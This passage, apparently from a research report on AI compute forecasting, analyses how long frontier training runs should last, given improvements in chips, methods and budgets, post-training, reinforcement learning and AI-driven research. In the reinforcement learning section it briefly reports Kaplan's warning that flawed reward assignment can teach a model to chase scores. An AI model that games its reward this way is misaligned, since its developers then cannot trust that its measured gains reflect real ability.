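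If a developer waits a month to start training, its chips will be about 2.3% better. If it has 60 months left, that month is only 1.7% of its training time, so it should wait. If it has 20 months left, the month is 5%, so it should start. The gain and the loss are equal at about 43 months, or 3.6 years.

In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, found the same rule for scientific computing. They assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. They also turned the question around, asking when scientists with a fixed amount of work should start if they want to finish as early as possible. If the work would take N months on today's computers, and the scientists wait s months before buying new ones, they finish after:

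**s + N × 2^(−s/18) months**

If computing power doubles every 18 months, scientists with a large enough job finish soonest if they wait until new computers can do the work in 18/ln 2 months, or 26 months. For work that would take 41 months today, they should wait a year, and they then finish about three months earlier than if they had started at once. They should immediately start anything that takes less than 26 months. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on computer simulations in physics, repeats the argument but warns that the steady growth in computing power it assumes is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

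The 1999 version needs no deadline, and it shows that 1/g is only an upper limit on run length. A developer planning a three-month run has no reason to extend it just because the formula gives 3.6 years.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

A developer that waits can also use better methods. Sevilla and colleagues accounted for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If methods improve at a rate g_S and chips at a rate g_H, the best length is 1/(g_H + g_S). They took g_S from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. This reduces the best length to 1.2 years, which is the source of their headline figure of 14 to 15 months.

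Budgets grow too. The compute in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, much faster than price-performance was improving, and Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to spending. They put the growth rate of spending, g_I, at 1.03 a year. The best length is 9.1 months if chips improve and budgets grow, and 6.5 months if methods improve as well.

Early versions of the article give 2.5 months for this last case because the calculation mistakenly used 3.84 for budget growth. Epoch AI corrected the calculation in June 2023, but the conclusion still gives the old figure.

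These results all assume that the developer buys every chip before the run starts. If it can add chips during the run, it has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, since money that arrives later can still go into the same run. Budget growth then cancels out of the formula, and if better chips are the only remaining reason to wait, the longest run worth doing is again 3.6 years.

Methods are harder to change once a run has started. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips but uses its original methods to the end. The best length, L, is then the solution of:

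**(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + g_S × g_I/(g_I + g_H)² × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1**

This has no neat algebraic solution, but a computer can find it easily. With the same growth rates as before, L is 10.2 months.

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation for better chips and better methods with newer estimates. Methods now improve 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x. Converting these yearly factors into continuous rates means taking their logarithms:

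**12 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 12 / (1.099 + 0.300) = 8.6 months**

Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run worth doing would last between 6.1 and 14.2 months. If runs keep getting longer at the rate Epoch AI projects, they would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI left rising budgets out because developers can add chips partway through a run. Leaving them out would be exactly right only if methods didn't improve, and the calculation assumes they do. Chips added late in a run use methods that are already old, so the more the cluster grows, the more the developer loses by starting early. The formula from May 2026 gives 6.8 months if budgets grow 2.5x a year, close to the growth in OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025, and 6.6 months if they triple every year. The nine-month figure is therefore probably a little too high on Epoch's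 own assumptions.

| What improves | 2022 values | Newer values |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 9.9 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets, with no chips added during the run | 6.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.8 months |

*The last column assumes yearly growth of 1.35x for chips, 3x for methods and 2.5x for budgets. Only the 8.6 months is Epoch AI's own result.*

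### What a run of the wrong length costs

The formula gives the best length, but it is also useful to know how much a developer loses by choosing another one. With a fixed budget and deadline, a run of length L gets this share of the largest possible effective compute, where L* is the best length:

**(L/L\*) × e^(1 − L/L\*)**

For a best length of 8.6 months, that gives:

| Run length | Share of the largest possible effective compute |
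|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |
| 36 months | 17% |

A year-long run loses only 6%, so running past nine months is a small mistake, but running for three years is a serious one. A developer is therefore unlikely to surprise everyone with a model it has trained in secret for years, because a shorter run would have produced a better model for the same money.

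One objection is that developers rarely have a fixed deadline and will often wait for a better result. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, so in any quarter, the laboratory that releases the model trained with the most compute will be the one whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not it planned this.

That reply works only if developers have similar resources. A developer with 50% more chips can train for three months and match a rival that trains for nearly nine, and differences of that size are common. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was about 40% larger than Anthropic's. On this argument, competition could rule out three-year runs, but it would give developers little reason to choose nine months over six or twelve.

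### How fast methods improve

The result depends most on how fast methods improve, which is also the least certain input. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates for pretraining, and their error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Researchers usually infer the rate from released models, often without knowing how much compute went into them. Some also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If that assumption is false, one of the estimates might be as much as nine times too high.

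The article's best guess is 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The longest worthwhile run would be 4.6 months at 10x, 12 months at 2x, and less than 3 months at 50x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about 6x, which gives 5.7 months. That study combines many tests into a single scale of capability and describes this as a simplification.

One good reason not to put 10x straight into the formula is that it includes progress in post-training, which a developer can apply to a model whose pretraining began long before. Only improvements that require starting training over are a reason to delay the run.

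Some improvements also save a larger share of compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments, an older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern Transformer at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few such designs, a developer with a fixed budget would gain less by waiting than the yearly figure suggests.

According to the article, better data may account for most of the progress. That affects the ceiling because developers can often change the data during a run.

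### Changing methods partway

Suppose that some improvements help only a run that starts later, while others can reach a run already under way. If the first kind grows at a rate w and the second at a rate m, the reasoning behind the simple formula gives:

**(e^(mL) − 1)/m = 1/w**

Improvements in chips count towards w if the developer buys all its chips at the start. If a developer can adopt half of the 3x yearly progress in methods (half in logarithmic terms) during a run, the best length rises from 8.6 months to about 11, and if it can adopt all of it, to about 17. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how easily a developer can upgrade a run.

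This assumes that a run upgraded partway through gets the full benefit of the new methods from then on, with nothing to undo, which is often too optimistic. OpenAI repeatedly changed the design and settings of the system it was training to play the video game Dota 2, then later trained a new system from scratch with the final setup. After about a fifth as much training, the new system beat the old one 98% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of starting again, because OpenAI needed the first run to arrive at the final setup. Still, it shows how much computation a developer can save by starting again.

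New chips can cause similar problems. They often have more memory or support different number formats, which changes the best shape for a model. A developer that moves an old model to new chips may get less performance from them than it would with a new model, and lower-precision arithmetic may make training unstable. Adding more chips of the same kind avoids most of this, but the developer forgoes the new chips' better price-performance.

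### Chips improve in jumps

The formula assumes that progress is smooth, but chips come in generations. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew by 49% a year on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

With methods improving 3x a year, the best run length is 8.0 months at the average rate, 10.4 months at the slow period's rate and 6.7 months at the fast period's rate. The jumps therefore change the best length by only a few months, about as much as Sevilla and colleagues expected.

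For a particular decision, though, the date of the next chip generation matters more than the average. In late 2024, Nvidia's GB200 offered about 1.9 times as much computing speed per dollar as the H100. A developer with nine months until its deadline would have gained by waiting for the GB200 if it could get the chips within about four months. With three months left, the chips would have had to come within about six weeks. Most runs are too short for a new generation to arrive in time, so their developers never face the choice the formula describes.

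Methods can also improve in jumps, which are harder to predict than a chip's release date. Sevilla and colleagues argue, without modelling it, that uncertainty favours shorter runs, because investors avoid tying up money for long when they don't know what is coming. But a developer can stop a run early if something better appears, which makes it less risky to start a long one.

### Buying or renting

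The simple formula counts the full price of the chips as a cost of the run, even though the developer can later use them for another run, serve customers with them or rent them out. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead counts only the value the hardware loses during the run. If a chip loses its value evenly over six years, it loses about 4% of that value during a three-month run.

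The result changes if a developer can rent as many chips as it likes for as long as it likes. A fixed budget buys the same number of chip-hours whether the run takes a week or a year, so a longer run doesn't get more computation. If rents keep falling, the developer should wait until just before the deadline and then train on an enormous number of chips for the shortest time that is technically possible. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't apply when a developer rents its chips and needs only a small part of the available capacity.

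The largest developers can't rent like that at the moment. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that AI laboratories dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, often for tens of thousands of chips each. By early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a developer that waited those five months would have paid 38% more for the same hardware.

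A laboratory with a long contract is much like one that owns its chips. Its fleet grows over time, and each run gets part of it. The formula for upgrades during a run covers this case too. Fleet growth counts as m because a run already under way can use the added chips, while better methods count as w because they require a fresh start. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2x a year. If a run always gets the same share of a fleet growing at that rate and methods improve 3x a year, the best length is 8.2 months.

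That is close to Epoch's 8.6 months, although the assumptions about buying are different. The formula still assumes a constant share, but a developer can borrow chips from its other projects for a short, intense run, in effect renting from itself. This makes short runs more attractive than the formula suggests.

### A test against past runs

In 2023 a student working with Epoch researchers tested the theory on data from past training runs. Of the 746 runs on the original list, only 95 had a training time and the other necessary details. The longest took 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit (5.4 months at the time) but none of the others. Falcon-180B, which took 180 days, would also exceed the strictest version with the newer values, but not the 6.8-month version.

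The student also checked whether developers made the trade-off that the theory describes, and they didn't seem to. On average, runs used chips that had been released two and a half years earlier and gave roughly half as much computing speed per dollar as the best available. If developers were delaying their runs to get better chips, the longer runs within any given year should have had worse hardware. That pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs.

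Longer runs got far more computation per dollar. Among runs of more than 100 hours, length accounted for about 85% of the variation in how much they got. The student took this as a sign that developers weren't trying to get as much computation as possible for their money, since they could have got more by training longer. People associated with the research group EleutherAI said much the same, telling the student that progress in chips and methods was too hard to predict for researchers to plan around.

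The student was more than 95% confident that the theory didn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that this would remain true. But the student thought the limits themselves were plausible. A rough estimate from the data alone gave a soft limit of about six months for runs before 2030.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The student charged each run for the full price of its chips, so doubling a run's length automatically doubles its computation per dollar. The link between the two is therefore partly a result of the calculation method. Old chips can also be a good choice, since their price can fall. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s, which went on sale in 2022, could still offer the best value for training in 2026. Many of the 95 runs were also much smaller than a frontier run, so their developers had less reason to optimise.

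Still, the main finding seems right. Developers don't choose run lengths by solving this equation, but Sevilla and colleagues had presented their result as an upper bound, and an Epoch researcher later defended it as one. The researcher wrote that developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. The researcher still expected a limit of around a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and methods kept improving at recent rates.

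This defence makes sense, because anything that makes a developer hurry will shorten its runs without changing the limit. But it also makes the theory hard to test, since runs shorter than the limit are consistent with it and defenders can blame longer ones on poor decisions. The six-month runs are evidence against the strictest version of the theory, but no run in the data was long enough to test the limit of nearly nine months. The best support for the limit is still the argument itself, which is strong against runs of several years but much weaker as a reason to prefer eight months to twelve.

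### Why developers usually stop sooner

A developer with a fixed set of chips can do one run of 8.6 months or almost three runs of three months each. If methods improve 3x a year, they are about 1.7 times as efficient when the last short run starts as they were at the beginning. The last model therefore gets about 58% as much effective compute as the single long run would. In return, the developer gets two earlier models that it can sell and learn from. It also finds out after three months whether its design works, while a developer doing one long run may not know yet.

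Long runs also compete with experiments. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, a guide for people who train models, advises against automatically training for as long as resources allow. A team may find better settings by running many short experiments and keeping the longest runs for models it hopes to launch. Better methods are the main reason to keep runs short, and a developer that gives up its experiments for a long run slows its own progress on them.

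The risk of failure also favors shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues note that bugs sometimes force developers to throw away half-finished runs, and a longer run puts more work at risk. A developer can limit the damage by saving checkpoints and testing the model as it trains, but some mistakes in the design or the data only become clear late in the run. If such a mistake forces the developer to start again after six months, it loses those six months even with a very good restart system.

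## Deciding whether a new model needs a full new run

A minimum pretraining time limits how often better models can appear only if each one needs a new pretraining run. In late November 2026, for example, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. That delay doesn't by itself hold up improvements to the models Anthropic already has.

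### Better models at the same pretraining loss

A few days later, Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, following a similar release by OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better, and post-training doesn't affect it. Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 lists these figures:

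| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Each company measures loss on its own text, so the losses can't be compared between companies.*

The three Sonnets came out within eight months, and their score rose 10.5 points with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's score rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

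Most of OpenAI's gain probably came from reinforcement learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI made o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. Epoch AI finds that after the first of these "reasoning models" appeared in September 2024, the highest score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

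The pattern may have lasted for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. That longer comparison is less certain, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and, after GPT-4, changed how it splits text into tokens.

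A developer may also have reached equal loss by pretraining a smaller, cheaper model instead of reusing the same base model, and that would still have taken a full run. The figures therefore show that capability can rise a long way without better pretraining, but they don't show how many pretraining runs the developers skipped.

### More post-training on the same base model

This route used to save a lot of time. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, that would take about two days, compared with 54 days for the pretraining.

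The saving can be much smaller now. Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign used about 7 million chip-hours, compared with about 3.2 million for its pretraining. A developer with a model like Beam would save no time by replacing a new pretraining run with another campaign of that size.

The gains from reinforcement learning also shrink as it goes on. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes them with an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey its authors have since updated, writes as:

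**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R is the model's score after C units of compute, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, three times C_mid produces 75% of the gain and nine times C_mid produces 90%. On a fixed set of chips, going from 75% to 90% therefore triples the length of the stage.

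Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes steady "log-linear" gains over thousands of steps, meaning that each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The middle of an S-curve looks almost the same, so steady gains don't show how close the ceiling is. But a developer can estimate the ceiling early in a run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a curve fitted to the first part of a 100,000 chip-hour run closely predicted the rest.

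A developer can raise the ceiling with new tasks or a better training method, without a new base model. A longer stage can also make some mistakes worse. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan warns that a flaw in how one assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores. If the developer discovers the flaw late, it may have to repeat part of the training.

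### Reusing an old model's parameters

In continued pretraining, a developer trains an existing model on more text, usually chosen to fill a gap. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that was trained this way. The main stage of continued pretraining covered 974 billion tokens and took about 25,000 chip-hours. Two further stages, including one for long documents, took about 5,000 chip-hours each. On 1,000 chips, all three would take about a day and a half. These figures leave out tests and discarded runs, so the whole project needed more chip-hours.

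For a larger model, the time saved depends mainly on how many tokens the run covers. If the 22-day example run covered 974 billion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would take about a day. Microsoft AI pretrained its base model on 30 trillion tokens and then used 3.55 trillion for midtraining. A developer that repeated only the midtraining with better data would process about a tenth as many tokens as a full run.

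Continued pretraining works best when the model lacks something specific, such as a language or recent facts. It is less useful for general improvement, because doubling a model's training data takes as long as the original run. Training on new data can also make a model forget some of what it learned earlier, so developers usually mix in old data, which makes the training longer.

Developers don't always label pretraining clearly. Kaplan points out that a developer facing a limit on pretraining could move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. A forecaster who counted only what the developer calls pretraining would then miss some of it.

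A developer can also save work by enlarging an existing model. They can copy some layers to make the model deeper, or copy parts of each layer to create the experts of a sparse model, and then continue training. The larger model starts with much of what the smaller one learned, but the copies become useful only as training makes them different. If this start saved 30% of the steps in the 22-day run, the run would still take about 15 days.

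Some design changes are hard to make in an existing model. Microsoft AI compared a model with experts in every second layer to one with experts in every layer. Both needed similar amounts of arithmetic to reach the same loss, but the model with experts in every second layer took only 73% of the training time. A developer whose old model has experts in every layer would probably have to start again to get this saving. Avoiding a restart also risks worse performance, since OpenAI's Dota 2 system did better after one.

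The conversions that take the least compute mostly change how a model runs. Converting the Indian-language model to 8-bit arithmetic took only 8 chip-hours. A conversion like that makes a model cheaper to use, and the developer can spend the saving on longer answers, but it doesn't teach the model anything.

### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student can learn faster than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher's answers show how to do a task and can include the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word. The student is also often smaller, which shortens each training step.

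The main drawback of distillation is that someone has to train the teacher first. A developer that is behind can use it to catch up, but the leading developer has no stronger model to copy. The leader can train a large model and quickly distill it into cheaper versions, but this doesn't shorten the time between one large model and the next.

Microsoft AI chose not to distill other companies' models. It accepts that distillation would have been faster, but considers imitated abilities less robust and harder to steer through a long period of reinforcement learning. This view was a design principle, and the company had an obvious interest in presenting a model built from scratch as better.

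Distillation can also shorten post-training by letting a developer do several parts at once. Microsoft AI trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities in one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using distillation from several teachers for this last step. If three specialists each need four weeks of training, training them in parallel takes four weeks plus the time to combine them, instead of twelve weeks in sequence.

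### Better tools and longer answers

A developer can improve a model's results without changing its parameters. The developer can let the model search the web or run code, have several copies check one another's work, or give the model more time to reason before it answers. These changes take only as long as writing and testing the software.

The extra computation comes later, each time someone uses the model. If the model writes ten times as much text per answer, each answer takes about ten times as long and occupies the chips for longer. Some of o3's lead over GPT-4o comes from the long chains of reasoning that reinforcement learning taught it to write. A model also gains little from generating more ideas if it can't tell which ones are good.

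机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration. Comparisons of capability scores are therefore more reliable within each company than between them.

### What new base models add

Large gains have also come with new base models. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, even though it was not a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning on an older base produced a larger gain, with o1 scoring 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, but the same training might have worked even better on GPT-4.5. A better base can also shorten the reinforcement learning stage. In the study behind the S-curve, a large sparse model matched an 8-billion-parameter model using one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

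Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, goes further. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Anthropic's models from 2026 give his view some support:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1, August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
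| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From June to August, the score rose by 4.7 points with almost no change in loss. From August to November, it rose by 11.7 points while the loss fell sharply. If the earlier pace had continued, the score would have risen by about 7 points in those three months, or 60% of the actual gain. By this rough estimate, better pretraining accounts for at most the other 40%, because post-training may also have improved faster, but four models are too few to split the gain reliably.

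The relationship between pretraining loss and capability scores isn't stable at OpenAI either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but capability scores didn't accelerate as much.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, limiting pretraining would do little to delay one. They say they are unsure how much further post-training can go without better pretraining, and they don't offer a calculation.

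They also point out that improvements in pretraining methods accumulate unused while a developer keeps the same base model. If methods improve 3x a year, then after a year the developer could pretrain an equally good model with a third of the compute, or a much better one with the same compute. A new run therefore becomes more attractive as the base model ages, even if post-training is still improving it.

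### How long reinforcement learning takes

Where post-training replaces a new run, the reinforcement learning stage has its own minimum length. In the simplest version, the model attempts a batch of tasks, the developer's software scores the attempts, and the chips update the parameters. The next batch of attempts then starts with the updated model. The length is:

**number of updates × (time for the slowest attempt + time for the update)**

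If each update has to wait for attempts that take two hours, 1,000 updates take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. More chips can run more attempts at once, but they can't shorten a single attempt much, because the model writes text one token at a time and sometimes has to wait for a program to finish. At 50 tokens per second, a two-hour attempt contains up to 360,000 tokens.

The slowest attempt matters because attempts vary so much in length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies slow attempts as a major cause of idle chips when models reason at length or use tools. Suppose the average attempt takes half an hour and the slowest takes two hours. If each chip handles one attempt and then waits for the slowest to finish, the chips are idle for about three quarters of the time on average.

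Published runs have been much faster than the 83-day example. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives times for training models to reason and write code, and *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) does so for small coding agents:

| Source | Model parameters | Steps | Run length | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reasoning | 7 billion | 6,000 | 19 hours | 11 seconds |
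| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reasoning | 32 billion | 8,000 | 44 hours | 20 seconds |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, coding agent | 32 billion | 4,000 | 16 hours | 14 seconds |
| *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* | 4 to 9 billion | 200 | 20–24 hours | 6–7 minutes |

The two runs with 32-billion-parameter models used 256 H100s each. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports a run of about ten days for a model of the same size on 64 H800s. That run was five and a half times as long as the 44-hour one but used about a third more chip-hours, so the number of chips may explain most of the difference in length. This comparison is loose because the methods also differed.

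All of these runs are tiny by frontier standards, and their times per update leave little room for long tasks. 5,000 updates would take about three weeks at six or seven minutes each, and more than a year at two hours each.

### Overlapping attempts and updates

Asynchronous training avoids much of the waiting by letting the model start new attempts before the previous update is complete. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a model trained over the internet, compares this with synchronous training, in which the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the model. In one-step asynchronous training, separate groups of chips do the two jobs at the same time, so each update uses attempts generated by the previous version of the model. If sending the new parameters to all the chips is slow, the attempts may be two or more updates old.

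The number of updates by which an attempt lags behind the model in training is its staleness. A developer that accepts more of it can update more often. With a maximum staleness of s, the time from the start of an attempt to the end of the update that uses it can cover s + 1 updates. The shortest average time per update is then:

**(attempt time + update time) / (s + 1)**

The time can't fall below what the training chips need for the update itself. Ignoring that limit, 1,000 updates take:

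| Time per attempt | No staleness | 1 update | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 3.5 days | 19 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 hours | 83 days | 42 days | 9 days | 5 days |
| 1 day | 1,000 days | 500 days | 111 days | 59 days |

The faster schedules need more chips because they run many more attempts at once. If each update uses 4,096 two-hour attempts, a staleness of 16 means about 70,000 attempts are in progress at any time. Asynchronous training therefore reduces waiting only if there are enough chips and old attempts are still useful.

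Some systems, including the training software described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), also replace the model's parameters in the middle of an attempt. An old version of the model then generates the beginning of a long attempt and a more recent version generates the end, so the average token is less stale than the oldest.

### What stale attempts cost

An old attempt comes from an earlier version of the model, so it may be a poor guide to how the current version should change. *GAC* (2026) measured the effect on seven reasoning tests. When attempts were 16 updates old, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 4 to 5 percentage points lower with two existing methods for handling stale data than with synchronous training. With a new correction, it scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. When attempts were 32 updates old, training collapsed under GRPO, a common method that compares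 several attempts at the same task, but remained stable with the correction.

Training can also look stable for a while and fail later. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that staleness and the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) together determine whether training collapses. A lower learning rate can stabilize training or only delay the collapse, so a developer can't rely on a short test to choose settings for a long run. A lower rate may also require more updates, which offsets some of the time saved.

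*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a tight limit on staleness sometimes makes the chips wait, while a loose one lets them train on older data. Long attempts are the most likely to exceed the limit. Discarding them wastes the work already done on them and leaves the model with fewer examples of the long tasks it most needs training on.

A similar problem arises at the start of a run, when short attempts finish first. If updates began immediately, the model would learn mainly from short attempts and might wrongly associate length with success. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* solves this by generating several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, which gives the long ones time to finish. With day-long tasks, that could add about a day to the run, which is a small delay.

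Developers can also shorten the longest attempts directly. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* interrupts attempts that go on too long, and its 100,000 chip-hour run followed the predicted curve even though it was asynchronous. *Anti-Length Shift* trains models to avoid needlessly long answers, which also reduces waiting. Neither method helps much when the task itself takes hours, such as an experiment that must finish before anyone can score it.

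A stage with two-hour attempts and 1,000 to 5,000 updates has a minimum length of about five days to six and a half weeks at a staleness of 8 to 16. The lower end assumes that corrections like the one in *GAC* work for frontier models, but the published test used a much smaller model. With day-long attempts, even 1,000 updates would take two to four months, as long as a traditional pretraining run. In that case, a developer could save time by mixing in shorter tasks or scoring parts of an attempt before it ends, if those teach the model enough.

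## Re-estimating each limit when AI systems direct the research

If AI systems chose, ran and interpreted most of a developer's experiments, the developer would probably find better training methods sooner. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability but have much less effect on the other terms in the run-length identity. Some parts of training could take longer than they do now.

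### An equal model sooner, or a better one in the same time

Epoch AI explains that a gain in efficiency lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Only the first option shortens the run. If new methods made training three times as efficient, a developer could cut the 59-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 150,000 H100s to 20 days and get an equally capable model. The developer could instead train for the full 59 days and get a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, or split the gain and get 1.7 times the effective compute in 34 days.

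So far developers have mostly chosen better models over shorter runs. The largest runs stayed near 90 days between 2023 and 2025 while methods improved severalfold. A developer that keeps making this choice won't shorten its runs, however good its AI researchers are. A forecast of shorter runs therefore needs a reason for developers to choose differently. One possible reason is that a model that does research is worth more to its developer if it can start a month earlier.

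Magic's roughly fiftyfold saving on the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how large the effect of the first option can be. With that saving, a run that would take 128 days on 2,048 chips would take about two and a half days. This is one comparison with one model, so it is weak evidence of the usual yearly gain.

### Going through the terms

The table changes one term of the identity at a time and leaves the others alone:

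| Term | Change | Effect on run length |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a given capability | Training becomes 10 times as efficient | 90% shorter |
| Number of chips | The fleet grows for three months at 2.2x a year | 18% shorter |
| Utilisation | Rises from 40% to 60% | 33% shorter |
| Useful time share | Rises from 77% to 95% | 19% shorter |

The last three changes together would cut the run by 56%, which is less than a threefold gain in efficiency would do alone. They also have limits, since utilisation and useful time can't exceed 100%.

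AI systems can't add many chips within the few months a run takes, because factories, buildings and power plants take longer to build. They may also leave fewer chips for the run, because they need chips for their own thinking as well as for experiments. Anthropic's AI-driven research already took an estimated 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. In the example fleet of 500,000 H100s, R&D has 250,000. If AI-driven research took 150,000 of those, the run would get 100,000 and last 88 days instead of 59.

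Better code could raise utilisation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every release. Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. But even perfect code would make a frontier run at 40% utilisation only 2.5 times faster on the same chips with the same arithmetic.

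AI systems could reduce some of the delays caused by failures, but not all of them. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which the company says would normally take two to three days. Similar help could shorten the search for silent data corruption, which took Meta hours or days per case. Technicians would still need as long to replace a broken machine, though a run with spares ready rarely has to wait for them. Experienced developers already spend about 95% of a run's time on useful work with up to 30,000 chips, so the largest gains would come on clusters of 100,000 or more, where slow restarts can waste half the time.

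### Fewer steps or only lighter ones

On a fixed set of chips, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the run ten times shorter wherever the gain comes from. The serial floor is different, because it depends on the number of steps and the shortest time each can take. In the 22-day example, 16,000 H100s trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Suppose AI researchers find a tenfold gain. It could come from better data, so that the model needs a tenth of the tokens, or from a better design that needs a tenth of the active parameters:

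| | Old method | A tenth of the tokens | A tenth of the active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 625,000 | 184,000 | 625,000 |
| Length on the same chips | 22 days | 2.2 days | 2.2 days |
| Shortest efficient length | 21 hours | 6 hours | 21 hours |

*The batch size shrinks with the data as Zhang and colleagues found, and the shortest efficient step takes 0.12 seconds.*

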